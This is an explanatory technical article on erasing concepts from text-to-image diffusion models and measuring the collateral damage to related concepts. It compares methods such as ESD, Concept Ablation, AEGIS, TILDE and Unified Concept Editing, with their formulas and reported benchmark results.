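# Protecting other content when a concept is erased from a diffusion model

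## How erasing one concept damages others, and how the damage is measured

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as a cartoon character, a painter's style, a real person or nudity. Developers use it to address concerns about copyright, privacy and offensive content because retraining a large model on cleaned data would cost far more. Erasing one concept usually changes others too. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used a method named Receler to erase "cat" from the generator Stable Diffusion. The edited model drew houses as before but failed on most lynxes and panthers. Such unwanted change is called collateral damage. The concepts most at risk are neighbors, which resemble the target but should be preserved.

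### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a latent, a compressed form of the image that a second network (an autoencoder) produces and can later decode into pixels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, a paper on an erasure method of the same name, give the training loss as

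$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at time step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $c$ is the text, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise, runs the network, takes away part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this, typically for 20 to 50 steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image.

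The diffusion model receives the prompt through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector, or embedding, for each. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into the same vector space, with matching pairs close together.

Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network are where those embeddings influence the picture. Each position in the latent produces a query vector. Each token embedding $e$ produces a key, $W_K e$, and a value, $W_V e$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices fixed after training. The layer then computes

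$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

with the queries, keys and values stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key. In words: the layer compares a position's query with every token's key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and hands that position the weighted average of the values. With the prompt "a horse in a field", a position where a horse is forming matches the key for "horse" and receives mostly the value for "horse". Keys mainly govern layout and values mainly govern appearance, which is why Li and colleagues edit only the value matrices. Many other erasure methods also work on $W_K$ and $W_V$, since this is the point where words become picture content.

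Samplers add one more device, classifier-free guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]$$

Most erasure experiments use a guidance scale $w$ of 7.5, so every image the model generates depends partly on its response to the empty prompt. An edit that disturbs that response therefore affects every image.

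Some erasure methods train an adapter, a small added module, instead of changing the original weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The layer then uses $W + BA$. For a 320 by 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 245,760 numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA adjusts 4,352. The correction can stay separate, so that a user can remove or scale it, or it can be added to $W$ permanently.

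### The general objective

Most erasure methods redirect the target concept toward an anchor concept, which is what the model should draw instead. For "Snoopy" the anchor might be "dog", or simply an empty prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write the shared recipe as a search for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)$$

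Here $f_W$ is the behavior of the original model, $f_{W+\Delta}$ is that of the edited model, and $D$ is a measure of difference. Depending on the method, this behavior may be the predicted noise or just the output of one attention layer. The first part is small when the edited model responds to the target $c_t$ as the original responded to the anchor $a$. The rest is the preservation term, which penalizes change to the other concepts, $C_r$. Raising the weight $\lambda$ protects these concepts better but makes the target more likely to survive.

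In principle, $C_r$ covers everything except the target. Nobody can list everything, so methods use a retain set, an explicit list of concepts to protect. A concept missing from the list gets no direct protection, but it may still suffer little damage if it resembles a listed concept or has little in common with the target.

The anchor affects the damage too. Zhang and colleagues held the algorithm and its settings fixed for ten target concepts and varied only the type of anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least and did less damage. Anchors far from the target in meaning suppressed it better but did the most damage, to neighboring concepts and to a wider pool of concepts.

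### Why the damage spreads

Erasing one concept damages others for two reasons. First, every prompt runs through the same weights. There is no separate $W_V$ for cats, so a change made to erase "cat" also applies when somebody types "house". Second, similar concepts point in similar directions in the model's internal spaces, so an edit along one direction moves everything that lies partly along it.

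A small calculation shows how the routes combine. Li and colleagues give a formula for the weight change that results when the preservation term is left out and only a mild penalty on the size of the change remains. For a single target with embedding $c_1$ and an anchor with embedding $c_*$, it reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{W(c_* - c_1)\,c_1^\top}{1 + \lVert c_1\rVert^2}$$

Apply this to some bystander concept $c_0$ and its output moves by

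$$\Delta c_0 = W(c_* - c_1)\,\frac{c_1 \cdot c_0}{1 + \lVert c_1\rVert^2}$$

Every bystander moves along the same line as the target, but by a different amount. If the embeddings have equal length, a close neighbor like the lynx, with a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.9, moves about nine-tenths as far as the target does. A distant concept like the house, with a similarity of about 0.1, moves about a tenth as far, and a concept at right angles to the target does not move.

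Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods on 5,056 prompts such as "small red metallic chair". The closer a retained concept was to the target, the less often the edited models drew it. Erasing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Erasing an object could also make its adjective move to another object in the prompt. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. CLIP detected such misplaced attributes in 35% of the unedited model's images and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure.

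The calculation above covers only text embeddings entering one layer, but concepts also overlap deeper in the network. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, recorded cross-attention activations in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and found horse, pony and donkey clustered together, and castle apart from them. By their estimate, 89% of the activation samples for "dog" lie close to those of a neighbor such as "puppy", against 27% for "castle". They argue that this overlap sets a minimum for the damage any robust erasure must do. They also tested FLUX, a newer generator with a different text encoder (T5). They measured no overlap in T5 for any of five targets, yet erasing dogs, cats or castles from FLUX still damaged neighboring concepts far more than unrelated ones. This suggests that keeping text embeddings apart would not be enough to prevent the damage.

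### CLIP score

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of the field, lists erasure success rate, CLIP score and FID among the widely adopted metrics. CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that a lower CLIP score for an erased concept indicates stronger removal, while retained concepts are judged by FID, where lower is better.

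A lower score on prompts for the erased concept indicates better erasure only until the concept is gone. After that, it mostly means that less of the rest of the prompt survived. In Li and colleagues' experiments, prompts for Snoopy scored 28.51 on the unedited model, 23.50 after their own method, SPEED, and 18.38 after RECE, a rival method that also edits weights by formula. But when 30 people recruited online judged samples of the images from erasing Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, they voted the character gone in 98.76% of cases for RECE and 98.47% for SPEED. RECE's score was five points lower because of what replaced Snoopy, for instance a landscape with no subject in it. Li and colleagues had an interest in this result, since SPEED had the less impressive score, but the votes support them.

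CLIP score is also fairly insensitive to visible defects. Amara and colleagues graded images for such defects with a second model, trained on human ratings. After "cat" was erased, the score, where higher means fewer defects, fell from 88 to between 72 and 75 under each of the three methods they graded. Edited models often drew the right animal but cropped it or misaligned its body parts, and an image like that can still match the word "tiger" well.

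Evaluating with CLIP can also be circular. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a CLIP text encoder, so the same network may both guide image generation and help score the result. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) did not use that encoder in its evaluation.

Measuring removal strength also requires checking that the target stays absent both when a prompt names it and when a prompt only implies it. A CLIP score on "a photo of Snoopy" covers only the first case. When Fuchi and Takagi asked a model with Van Gogh's style erased for "a painting of starry night", it still produced an image in his style.

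### FID

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image classifier called Inception v3 turns each image into a feature vector, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\right)$$

The meaning of an FID score depends on which images the edited model's output is compared with. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses real photographs, so a low FID indicates realistic images. Li and colleagues use the original model's images of the same retained concept, so a low FID indicates that little has changed. This second comparison is the usual measure of collateral damage. An unedited model would score a perfect zero on it, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how well the concept was removed.

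FID also does not test whether the retained concept is still recognizable. Li and colleagues also report scores for Mickey Mouse after Snoopy is erased. Under Concept Ablation, an early fine-tuning method, Mickey's FID was 37.08, clearly worse than the 24.87 under Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which computes its weight change by formula. Yet his CLIP score was 26.63, almost the same as the 26.62 before any edit. The pictures had changed, but by CLIP's measure they still showed Mickey. Under MACE, which trains an adapter for each erased concept, the FID was 105.97 and the CLIP score fell to 23.46, so Mickey himself was becoming less recognizable. FID alone would show more damage under MACE, but not that the damage was of a different kind.

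Fuchi and Takagi also object that FID relies on Inception v3, which learned its features from ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, and suits other material poorly. They replace FID with CMMD, which compares CLIP features and gives stable results with few images, whereas FID runs high when the sets are small. Li and colleagues had 800 images for each character and only 300 for each artistic style, so even within their paper, an FID of 25 for both Pikachu and Gauguin would not mean that both had changed by the same amount.

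### Classifier accuracy and the harmonic mean

A more direct test is to run a classifier on the generated images. Its accuracy should be low on erased concepts and high on retained ones. For celebrities, Li and colleagues used Giphy's face detector. For objects, researchers often use CLIP to choose the label from a list that best matches the image, or put yes-or-no questions to a model that can answer questions about images.

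Accuracy measures whether a concept is recognizable, which FID misses, but it doesn't measure image quality, and it depends on the label list. In Amara and colleagues' results, the unedited model scored 53% on "seal". After three of their five methods were used to erase "seal", the score rose to between 67% and 74%. The classifier had probably been confusing plain seals with close relatives such as sea lions. Whatever the cause, a 15-point change in a single concept's accuracy may have little to do with erasure.

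To get one number out of two, many papers take the harmonic mean of removal and retention:

$$H = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Acc}_e} + \dfrac{1}{\text{Acc}_r}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_e$ is accuracy on erased concepts and $\text{Acc}_r$ accuracy on retained ones. When Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with UCE, the detector recognized none of the erased people and only 20.92% of the 100 others who should have survived. That gives $2 / (1/1 + 1/0.2092) = 2 / 5.78 = 0.346$, or 34.6%. An ordinary average would have been a respectable-looking 60.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the worse of the two figures, which is the reason for using it.

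The harmonic mean $H$ still doesn't show whether erasure or preservation failed. In the same test, MACE left 4.8% of erased celebrities recognizable and kept 80.2% of the others, for an $H$ of 87.06%. A method that left 19.8% recognizable and kept 95.2% would get the same score, but a company under a court order to erase those celebrities would prefer MACE's result. Amara and colleagues use a three-part version that also measures the removal of synonyms such as "kitten". For visually similar objects, the highest score, 77.6, goes to Receler, even though it failed to preserve lynxes. UCE preserved neighbors best by a wide margin but scored 49.3 because it left too many of the targets in place.

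### Comparing scores across papers

Much of the disagreement between papers comes from which concepts they test. A common check uses captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most COCO concepts have little to do with the erased one, so the check measures general usability but misses closely related concepts. In the MACE run where Mickey's FID passed 100, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 26.53 to 26.09.

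UCE shows how far apart the results can lie. Four papers report its accuracy on things it should have kept, all on Stable Diffusion v1.4:

- Amara and colleagues found 82.7% on visually similar objects, against 85.0% before the edit.
- Saha and colleagues, with their multi-adjective prompts, found 67%, against 92%.
- Wang and colleagues put it at 88.6 for close neighbors, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100.
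- Li and colleagues found the 20.92% above, against 89.66%, after erasing 100 people at once.

None of these need be wrong. They come from different targets, prompts, classifiers and numbers of erased concepts.

Papers also use different samplers. Li and colleagues generate each image in 20 steps with DPM-Solver. Wang and colleagues use 50 steps with DDIM, as does *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which also reports CMMD in place of FID. The same starting noise gives a different image under each sampler, and so a different baseline. If scores from these papers were put in one table, the ranking would reflect the test conditions as well as the methods. Only comparisons in which one team ran all the methods under one setup are worth trusting, and even those need some caution. Fuchi and Takagi note that several benchmarks were introduced together with a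 new erasure method from the same team, which could have chosen a test that favors its method.

Most tests still use Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) runs its main experiments on it. Using the same model makes results slightly easier to compare, but limits how far they apply to current generators. FLUX, for example, processes text and image jointly and lacks the separate cross-attention layers that many methods edit. A target that looks safe to erase in one model may also not be safe in the next, because its overlap with other concepts can change. For "castle", that overlap was only 27% in v1.4 but is 72% in the later SDXL, by Wang and colleagues' estimate.

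## Concept Ablation: fine-tuning with a loss on what should be kept

Many erasure methods fine-tune the model, continuing its training with a loss that falls as the target concept disappears. Such a loss does not by itself protect other concepts. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which uses a loss of this kind. Concept Ablation, which appeared in the same month, adds a second loss on images that the model should still be able to generate.

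### Erasing with negative guidance alone

ESD trains the model against a frozen copy of the original. Let $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ be the edited model's noise prediction for prompt $c$ and $\epsilon_0(c)$ the original's, leaving out the latent and the time step. Training minimizes

$$\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_t) - \big[\epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\,(\epsilon_0(c_t) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing))\big] \Big\rVert^2$$

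The part in square brackets is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets its strength. After training, the words "Van Gogh" therefore steer the picture away from Van Gogh. This avoids having to choose an anchor but gives no control over what appears in the target's place.

This loss includes no other concept, so it doesn't change if an update ruins the model's imitations of Monet. The only protection is the choice of which weights to train, which differs between ESD's two variants. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so its effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Gandikota and colleagues recommended it for artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network, which don't receive the prompt directly. This suits a target like nudity, which can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it, but it also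 ties the edit less closely to the target's name.

### Mapping the target to an anchor

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the user choose an anchor concept to replace the target. For Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat, the anchor is "cat". ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. A program then replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each anchor prompt $a$ to make a target prompt $c_t$. Each training example consists of an image of an ordinary cat, the anchor prompt that produced it, and the matching target prompt.

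The aim is to make the distribution of images for $c_t$ match the distribution for $a$, with the mismatch measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian whose center depends on the predicted noise, so the divergence comes down to a distance between noise predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(a)] - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert\big]$$

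Both predictions are for the same noisy cat picture, and $w_t$ weights the time steps. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means training holds the anchor's prediction fixed and adjusts only the target's.

Ideally, that fixed number would come from the original model. To avoid holding two large networks in memory, Kumari and colleagues take it from the model being trained and assume its response to "cat" stays about the same. The assumption matters because the loss is zero whenever the two prompts give the same prediction, even if both predictions have become worthless.

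They also tried a simpler version, which trains on deliberately mislabeled pairs, such as an ordinary cat with the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that was actually added to the cat picture, so this is the standard diffusion loss with a wrong caption.

### The loss on anchor images

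To either version, Kumari and colleagues add the standard diffusion loss on the same images with their correct captions:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a) \rVert\big]$$

They add this term because the target's name often contains the anchor's. "Grumpy Cat" includes the token "cat", so training that changes the response to "Grumpy Cat" can easily change the response to "cat". The term also helps keep the assumption behind $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ true.

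The idea comes from personalization, where the aim is to add a concept. DreamBooth (Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a model on a handful of photographs of, say, one person's dog, captioned with a rare token: "a [V] dog". Without a safeguard, the model starts to draw that dog whenever a prompt mentions any dog. DreamBooth therefore has the original model draw a set of ordinary dogs beforehand and trains on both sets together:

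$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\text{a [V] dog}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(\text{a dog}) \rVert^2$$

The second half is the prior-preservation loss, "prior" meaning what the model already knew about dogs. Concept Ablation uses it almost unchanged.

The general objective in the previous section penalizes any difference between the new and old models' predictions. The anchor loss is looser because it trains the model to denoise pictures that the old model drew. The edited model should still draw plausible cats, but the same starting noise may now give a different cat. The loss also covers only what is in the 200 prompts. Siamese cats are protected to the extent that they share weights with "cat". When the target is the *Star Wars* robot R2D2 and the anchor is "robot", nothing directly protects BB8, another *Star Wars* robot. For styles, the anchor is painting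 in general, which is broad, but nothing ensures that Monet is well represented in it.

The mapping loss protects other content even less. It helps only indirectly, because turning Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat is a smaller change than turning it into noise.

### The 2023 results

Kumari and colleagues tested four characters or individual animals, four artists and eight memorized images, which are training images that the model reproduced almost exactly. Their baseline was trained to raise the diffusion loss on the target, with a penalty on the distance between the new and old weights. With longer training, the baseline produced increasingly noisy images and damaged concepts near the target. Both versions of Concept Ablation did better. The version that matches predictions converged faster than the one with wrong captions and preserved neighbors as well or better, so Kumari and colleagues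 used it in the remaining experiments. For the memorized images, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

Preservation was good, but Monet's style sometimes degraded when the target was Van Gogh. The main experiments all include the anchor loss, so they don't isolate its contribution to preservation.

Two other comparisons show a tradeoff between removal and preservation. Training only the key and value matrices in cross-attention preserved neighboring concepts slightly less well than training only the text embedding, but it removed the target more reliably when a prompt misspelled the target's name. Training on images of the target instead of the anchor let the method remove famous Van Gogh paintings that the standard version still generated when a prompt gave only the title. When the target was a character, the same change lowered the CLIP scores of neighboring concepts.

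### How ESD and Concept Ablation fare in later tests

The most informative retest is in *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes its own method. The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate eight images for each of 20 prompts per concept. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each concept was present, and a language model to choose the neighbors, such as Squirtle and Charmander for Pikachu. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of target images in which Qwen2.5-VL detected no target, and "kept" is its accuracy on neighbors.

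| Method | Objects: removed / kept | Characters: removed / kept | Styles: removed / kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74 / 58 | 98 / 31 | 55 / 81 |
| ESD-x | 77 / 58 | 97 / 30 | 70 / 71 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 / 91 | 97 / 54 | 86 / 72 |
| TILDE | 97 / 72 | 98 / 60 | 88 / 76 |

The character figures are averages over Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi and Mickey Mouse. They exclude Pikachu because the paper lists every retention and CLIP score for ESD-x on Pikachu as zero, which looks like a failed run.

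Which weights were fine-tuned made little difference for ESD. Its two variants preserved the same share of neighboring concepts for objects and nearly the same share for characters. For styles, ESD-u preserved more neighboring concepts but removed less of the target style.

Concept Ablation kept more neighbors than ESD on objects and characters, but its 91% for objects is partly due to weak erasure, since a model that barely changes will preserve its neighbors. With "dog" as the target, it kept every neighbor but removed the dog from only 23% of images. With "cat", it kept 99% and removed 33%. It did better with "banana", removing 91% and keeping 94%. The characters allow a fairer comparison because all the methods removed the target almost completely. There, Concept Ablation, which combines the anchor loss with mapping to an anchor, kept 54% of neighbors, against about 30% for ESD. When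 the target was Mickey Mouse, Concept Ablation kept only 32%.

Concept Ablation looks worse on FID. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reprints results from an earlier evaluation in which the target was Snoopy. Pictures of dogs, the anchor that Kumari and colleagues had used for Snoopy, had an FID of 27.76, and pictures of legislators had 27.36. The dogs had therefore changed about as much as the legislators, which have no connection to Snoopy. This is consistent with a loss that trains the model to produce plausible dogs, not the same dogs as before. When Mickey and SpongeBob were added as targets, the FID for Pikachu rose from 29.68 to 51.20.

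Concept Ablation's removal also looks weaker under attacks that try to recover the target. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind SPEED) attacked models that had been edited to remove Van Gogh's style. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that constructs prompts without access to the edited model, recovered the style in 82% of cases after Concept Ablation and 42% after ESD. Concept Ablation preserved general image quality better, with an FID of 17.50 compared with 18.71 for ESD and 16.70 before any edit. The paper's figures for two other attacks are identical across three pairs of methods, probably through a copying error, so they are not used here.

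ESD has its own gap, because it can miss prompts that imply a concept without naming it. After Wang and colleagues used it to erase "horse", the model could still generate donkeys, but it also generated horses when the prompt described a jockey and left out the word "horse". Li and colleagues found something similar when they erased "nudity" with ESD. The model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, while those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less.

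### Penalizing movement of the weights

A retain loss protects concepts through examples. Another option is to penalize changes to the weights, so that the model stays close to its old behavior even on prompts the examples don't cover.

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, combine both. They borrow from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. One borrowed technique, elastic weight consolidation, charges for each weight's movement according to how much that weight matters:

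$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ is its Fisher information, the average squared slope of the model's log-likelihood with respect to that weight. A high $F_i$ means a small change to the weight has a large effect on the output. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 if $F_i$ is 100 and only 0.005 if $F_i$ is 1. Training therefore erases the concept mostly by changing weights that have little effect on the output.

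The other technique is generative replay: the original model draws pictures of concepts to retain, and training continues on them. *Memory Replay GANs* (2018) had proposed replay for image generators as an alternative to the weight penalty. For a diffusion model, the combined loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(c_t)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0(c_r)}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(c_r)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

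where $q$ is a set of substitute images that the user picks for the target, and $p_0(c_r)$ is what the original model draws for a retained prompt $c_r$. The first two parts resemble Concept Ablation's wrong-caption loss and its anchor loss, except that the retained prompts need not be about the anchor. The penalty adds some cover for concepts outside the replayed set. It is a blunt kind of cover, though. $F_i$ is an average, so a weight that matters only for one rare concept can get a low value, and the sum ignores the effect of moving several weights together.

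*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) compared the three 2023 methods on nudity. On I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the unedited model gave nude images for 17.9% of prompts. Selective Amnesia reduced this to 6.2% and ESD to 14.0%, while Concept Ablation barely changed it, at 17.8%. The two methods with a preservation term also lost more image quality on ordinary captions, where FID rose by 7.62 under Selective Amnesia and 7.41 under Concept Ablation, against 1.47 under ESD, which has no such term.

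AEGIS drops the retained examples and the Fisher values and keeps only a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights, $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$. Its erasing part extends ESD. It searches for an embedding closer to the center of the family of related words than the embedding for "nudity" is, and applies negative guidance away from that embedding instead. It also trains on adversarial prompts that still make the model generate the concept.

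The new part on the preservation side is how the two goals combine. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ the gradient of the distance penalty. If a step along $-g_e$ would not take the weights farther from the original, AEGIS applies no penalty. If it would, the update becomes

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

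With $\omega = 1$, $\hat g$ is perpendicular to $g_r$, so the weights can move around the original weights at a roughly constant distance but not directly away from them. Training starts with $\omega = 0$, so that erasure can begin freely, and then raises $\omega$ toward 1.

When the erased concept was nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the edited model's own gradients to find prompts, succeeded in 8.45% of cases after AEGIS and 73.24% after ESD. FID was 17.43 for AEGIS, 18.18 for ESD and 16.70 for the unedited model. When Li and colleagues replaced AEGIS's weight penalty with a retain loss on COCO objects, FID worsened to 18.15 and the attack success rate rose slightly to 9.93%. They suggest that a small retain set cannot represent everything the model learned. Keeping the penalty but removing the projection raised FID to 19.84 and the attack success rate to 26.24%. Fixing $\omega$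 at 1 throughout lowered FID to 17.31 but raised the attack success rate to 14.08%.

These figures for general quality are good, but the tests include no neighboring concepts. A penalty that treats all weights alike cannot give extra protection to the concepts most at risk. Robustness also depended on the model. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 26.76% of cases.

### Changing only the weights tied to the target

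ESD's two variants differ in which types of layer they fine-tune. TRUST, a method by Mansi and colleagues, instead selects individual weights in the cross-attention matrices and calls these weights concept neurons. The edited model generates an image of the target, CLIP scores the image against the target's name, and TRUST computes how much each weight affects that score. A mask restricts updates to weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Because the set of selected weights shifts during training, TRUST recomputes the mask after every update.

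One version of the training loss penalizes the number of weights in the mask. A count changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and the published algorithm lists no smooth substitute for it. The other version penalizes sensitivity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSR}} = \beta\,\log\left|\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(c_t)}{\partial \theta}\right| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prev}}$$

The first term makes the predicted noise for the target depend less on the selected weights. Since it contains a derivative, minimizing it requires second derivatives, which make up the Hessian matrix. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the method as using "Hessian-based regularization". This regularization term erases the target, unlike the Fisher penalty, which protects other content. Here, the mask and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prev}}$, an ordinary retain loss on captioned COCO photographs, provide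 that protection.

Mansi and colleagues tested how well the mask works on its own. When they erased "dog" without the retain loss, pictures of cats deteriorated but those of mountains and rocks did not. They also switched off the selected neurons without any training. Switching off 23 of them removed Van Gogh's style but damaged unrelated pictures, including one of a realistic man. After they switched off the 14 for "dog", the model could still draw dogs. So some of these weights affect several concepts, and a concept like "dog" is spread well beyond the weights that score highest for it.

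With the retain loss, the measured damage to other concepts was small. One experiment split 80 COCO concepts in half, used one half as the retain set during training, and compared CLIP scores. The score fell from 0.3101 to 0.3053 on the listed concepts and from 0.3091 to 0.3068 on the others, so the unlisted concepts did no worse. This was an easy test because most of the 80 are everyday things that have little in common with any one target. A harder test used prompts for various objects in Van Gogh's style. The style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183, and the object score fell from 0.933 to 0.817. The object scores fell mainly for roses, flowers and trees, which Van Gogh often painted. Removal was strong with the count penalty, and the UnlearnDiffAtk attack recovered nudity in only 1.18% of cases.

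### Staying close to the original distribution of images

George and colleagues argue that a method should first specify which images the edited model ought to produce. The ideal, in their view, is a model trained from scratch without the target. Since nobody can train one for every request, TILDE stays as close as possible to the original model while limiting how strongly the target shows up in the images. This problem has an exact solution:

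$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_0(x \mid c)\,e^{-E(x)}$$

where $p_0(x \mid c)$ is the original probability of image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $E(x)$ is a penalty for showing the target. Suppose that half of a prompt's images show Pikachu, 30% show a rabbit and 20% show a mouse. A large penalty on Pikachu leaves 60% rabbits and 40% mice, in the same three-to-two ratio as before. There is no anchor, and images without the target keep their relative frequencies.

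In practice, the penalty $E$ depends on $s$, the CLIP similarity between the image and a few descriptions of the target. $E$ is zero when $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$ of about 0.2, and $k\,(e^{10(s-\tau)} - 1)$ above it. With $\tau = 0.22$ and $k = 5$, the largest $k$ tested, an image with a similarity of 0.30 keeps about 0.2% of its former weight.

To reach this distribution, TILDE trains a LoRA adapter. At each denoising step, the loss compares the change the adapter makes to the model's output with the change the penalty requires. The penalty requires no change where the predicted final image falls below the threshold, so training there favors the original behavior. Without the threshold, TILDE removed Pikachu from every image, but accuracy on neighboring concepts fell from 76% to 8%.

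By default, TILDE trains only on prompts for the target, without a retain set. It removed more than Concept Ablation in every category of the table above, and on characters and styles it also kept more neighbors. On objects it kept 72% of neighbors, compared with 91% for Concept Ablation, because it actually removed the cats and dogs. Its weakest case among the objects was "dog", where it removed 94% and kept 59% of neighbors. George and colleagues found that adding retain prompts still helped. For Pikachu, neighbor accuracy rose from 76% to 82% with general prompts and to 84% with prompts for related concepts, while removal stayed at 98% or better. Amara and colleagues note that how best to choose such concepts is still an open question.

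The model that never saw the target is used only in the evaluation, in a form that takes less compute. George and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on a collection of styled images with one style left out, then measured how far each edited model's distribution lay from that reference. TILDE scored 130, Concept Ablation 152, ESD-x 200 and ESD-u 254, where lower is closer. UCE scored 138, although it had removed styles from only 29% of images in the main test, so closeness to the reference is weak evidence of removal. TILDE took three to five hours to train per concept on an A100 GPU, while Kumari and colleagues reported about five minutes for Concept Ablation.

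## Unified Concept Editing: a preservation term inside a formula

Concept Ablation takes minutes to train for each concept, and TILDE takes hours. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training because it calculates the new weights from a formula, which takes about a second for one concept. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, could use a formula because they edited only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, where the model's response to a word is still a plain multiplication.

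### Erasure as a least-squares problem

A token with embedding $e$ has key $W_K e$ and value $W_V e$, which don't depend on the picture or the time step. Making the model respond to "Kelly McKernan", an illustrator, as it would to "art" therefore means solving one linear equation for each matrix $W$, $(W + \Delta)c_t = Wa$, where $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, $c_t$ is the target's embedding and $a$ is the anchor's. For nudity, the anchor is the empty prompt. When a name has several tokens, UCE uses the last one's embedding, which also reflects the earlier tokens because CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right.

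A retained concept $c_r$ adds another equation, $(W + \Delta)c_r = Wc_r$, which simplifies to $\Delta c_r = 0$. With many concepts, the equations may conflict, so UCE minimizes the total squared error instead. Li and colleagues, the team behind SPEED, write the objective with a weight on each part:

$$\alpha\sum_t \lVert (W+\Delta)c_t - Wa_t \rVert^2 + \beta\sum_r \lVert \Delta c_r \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

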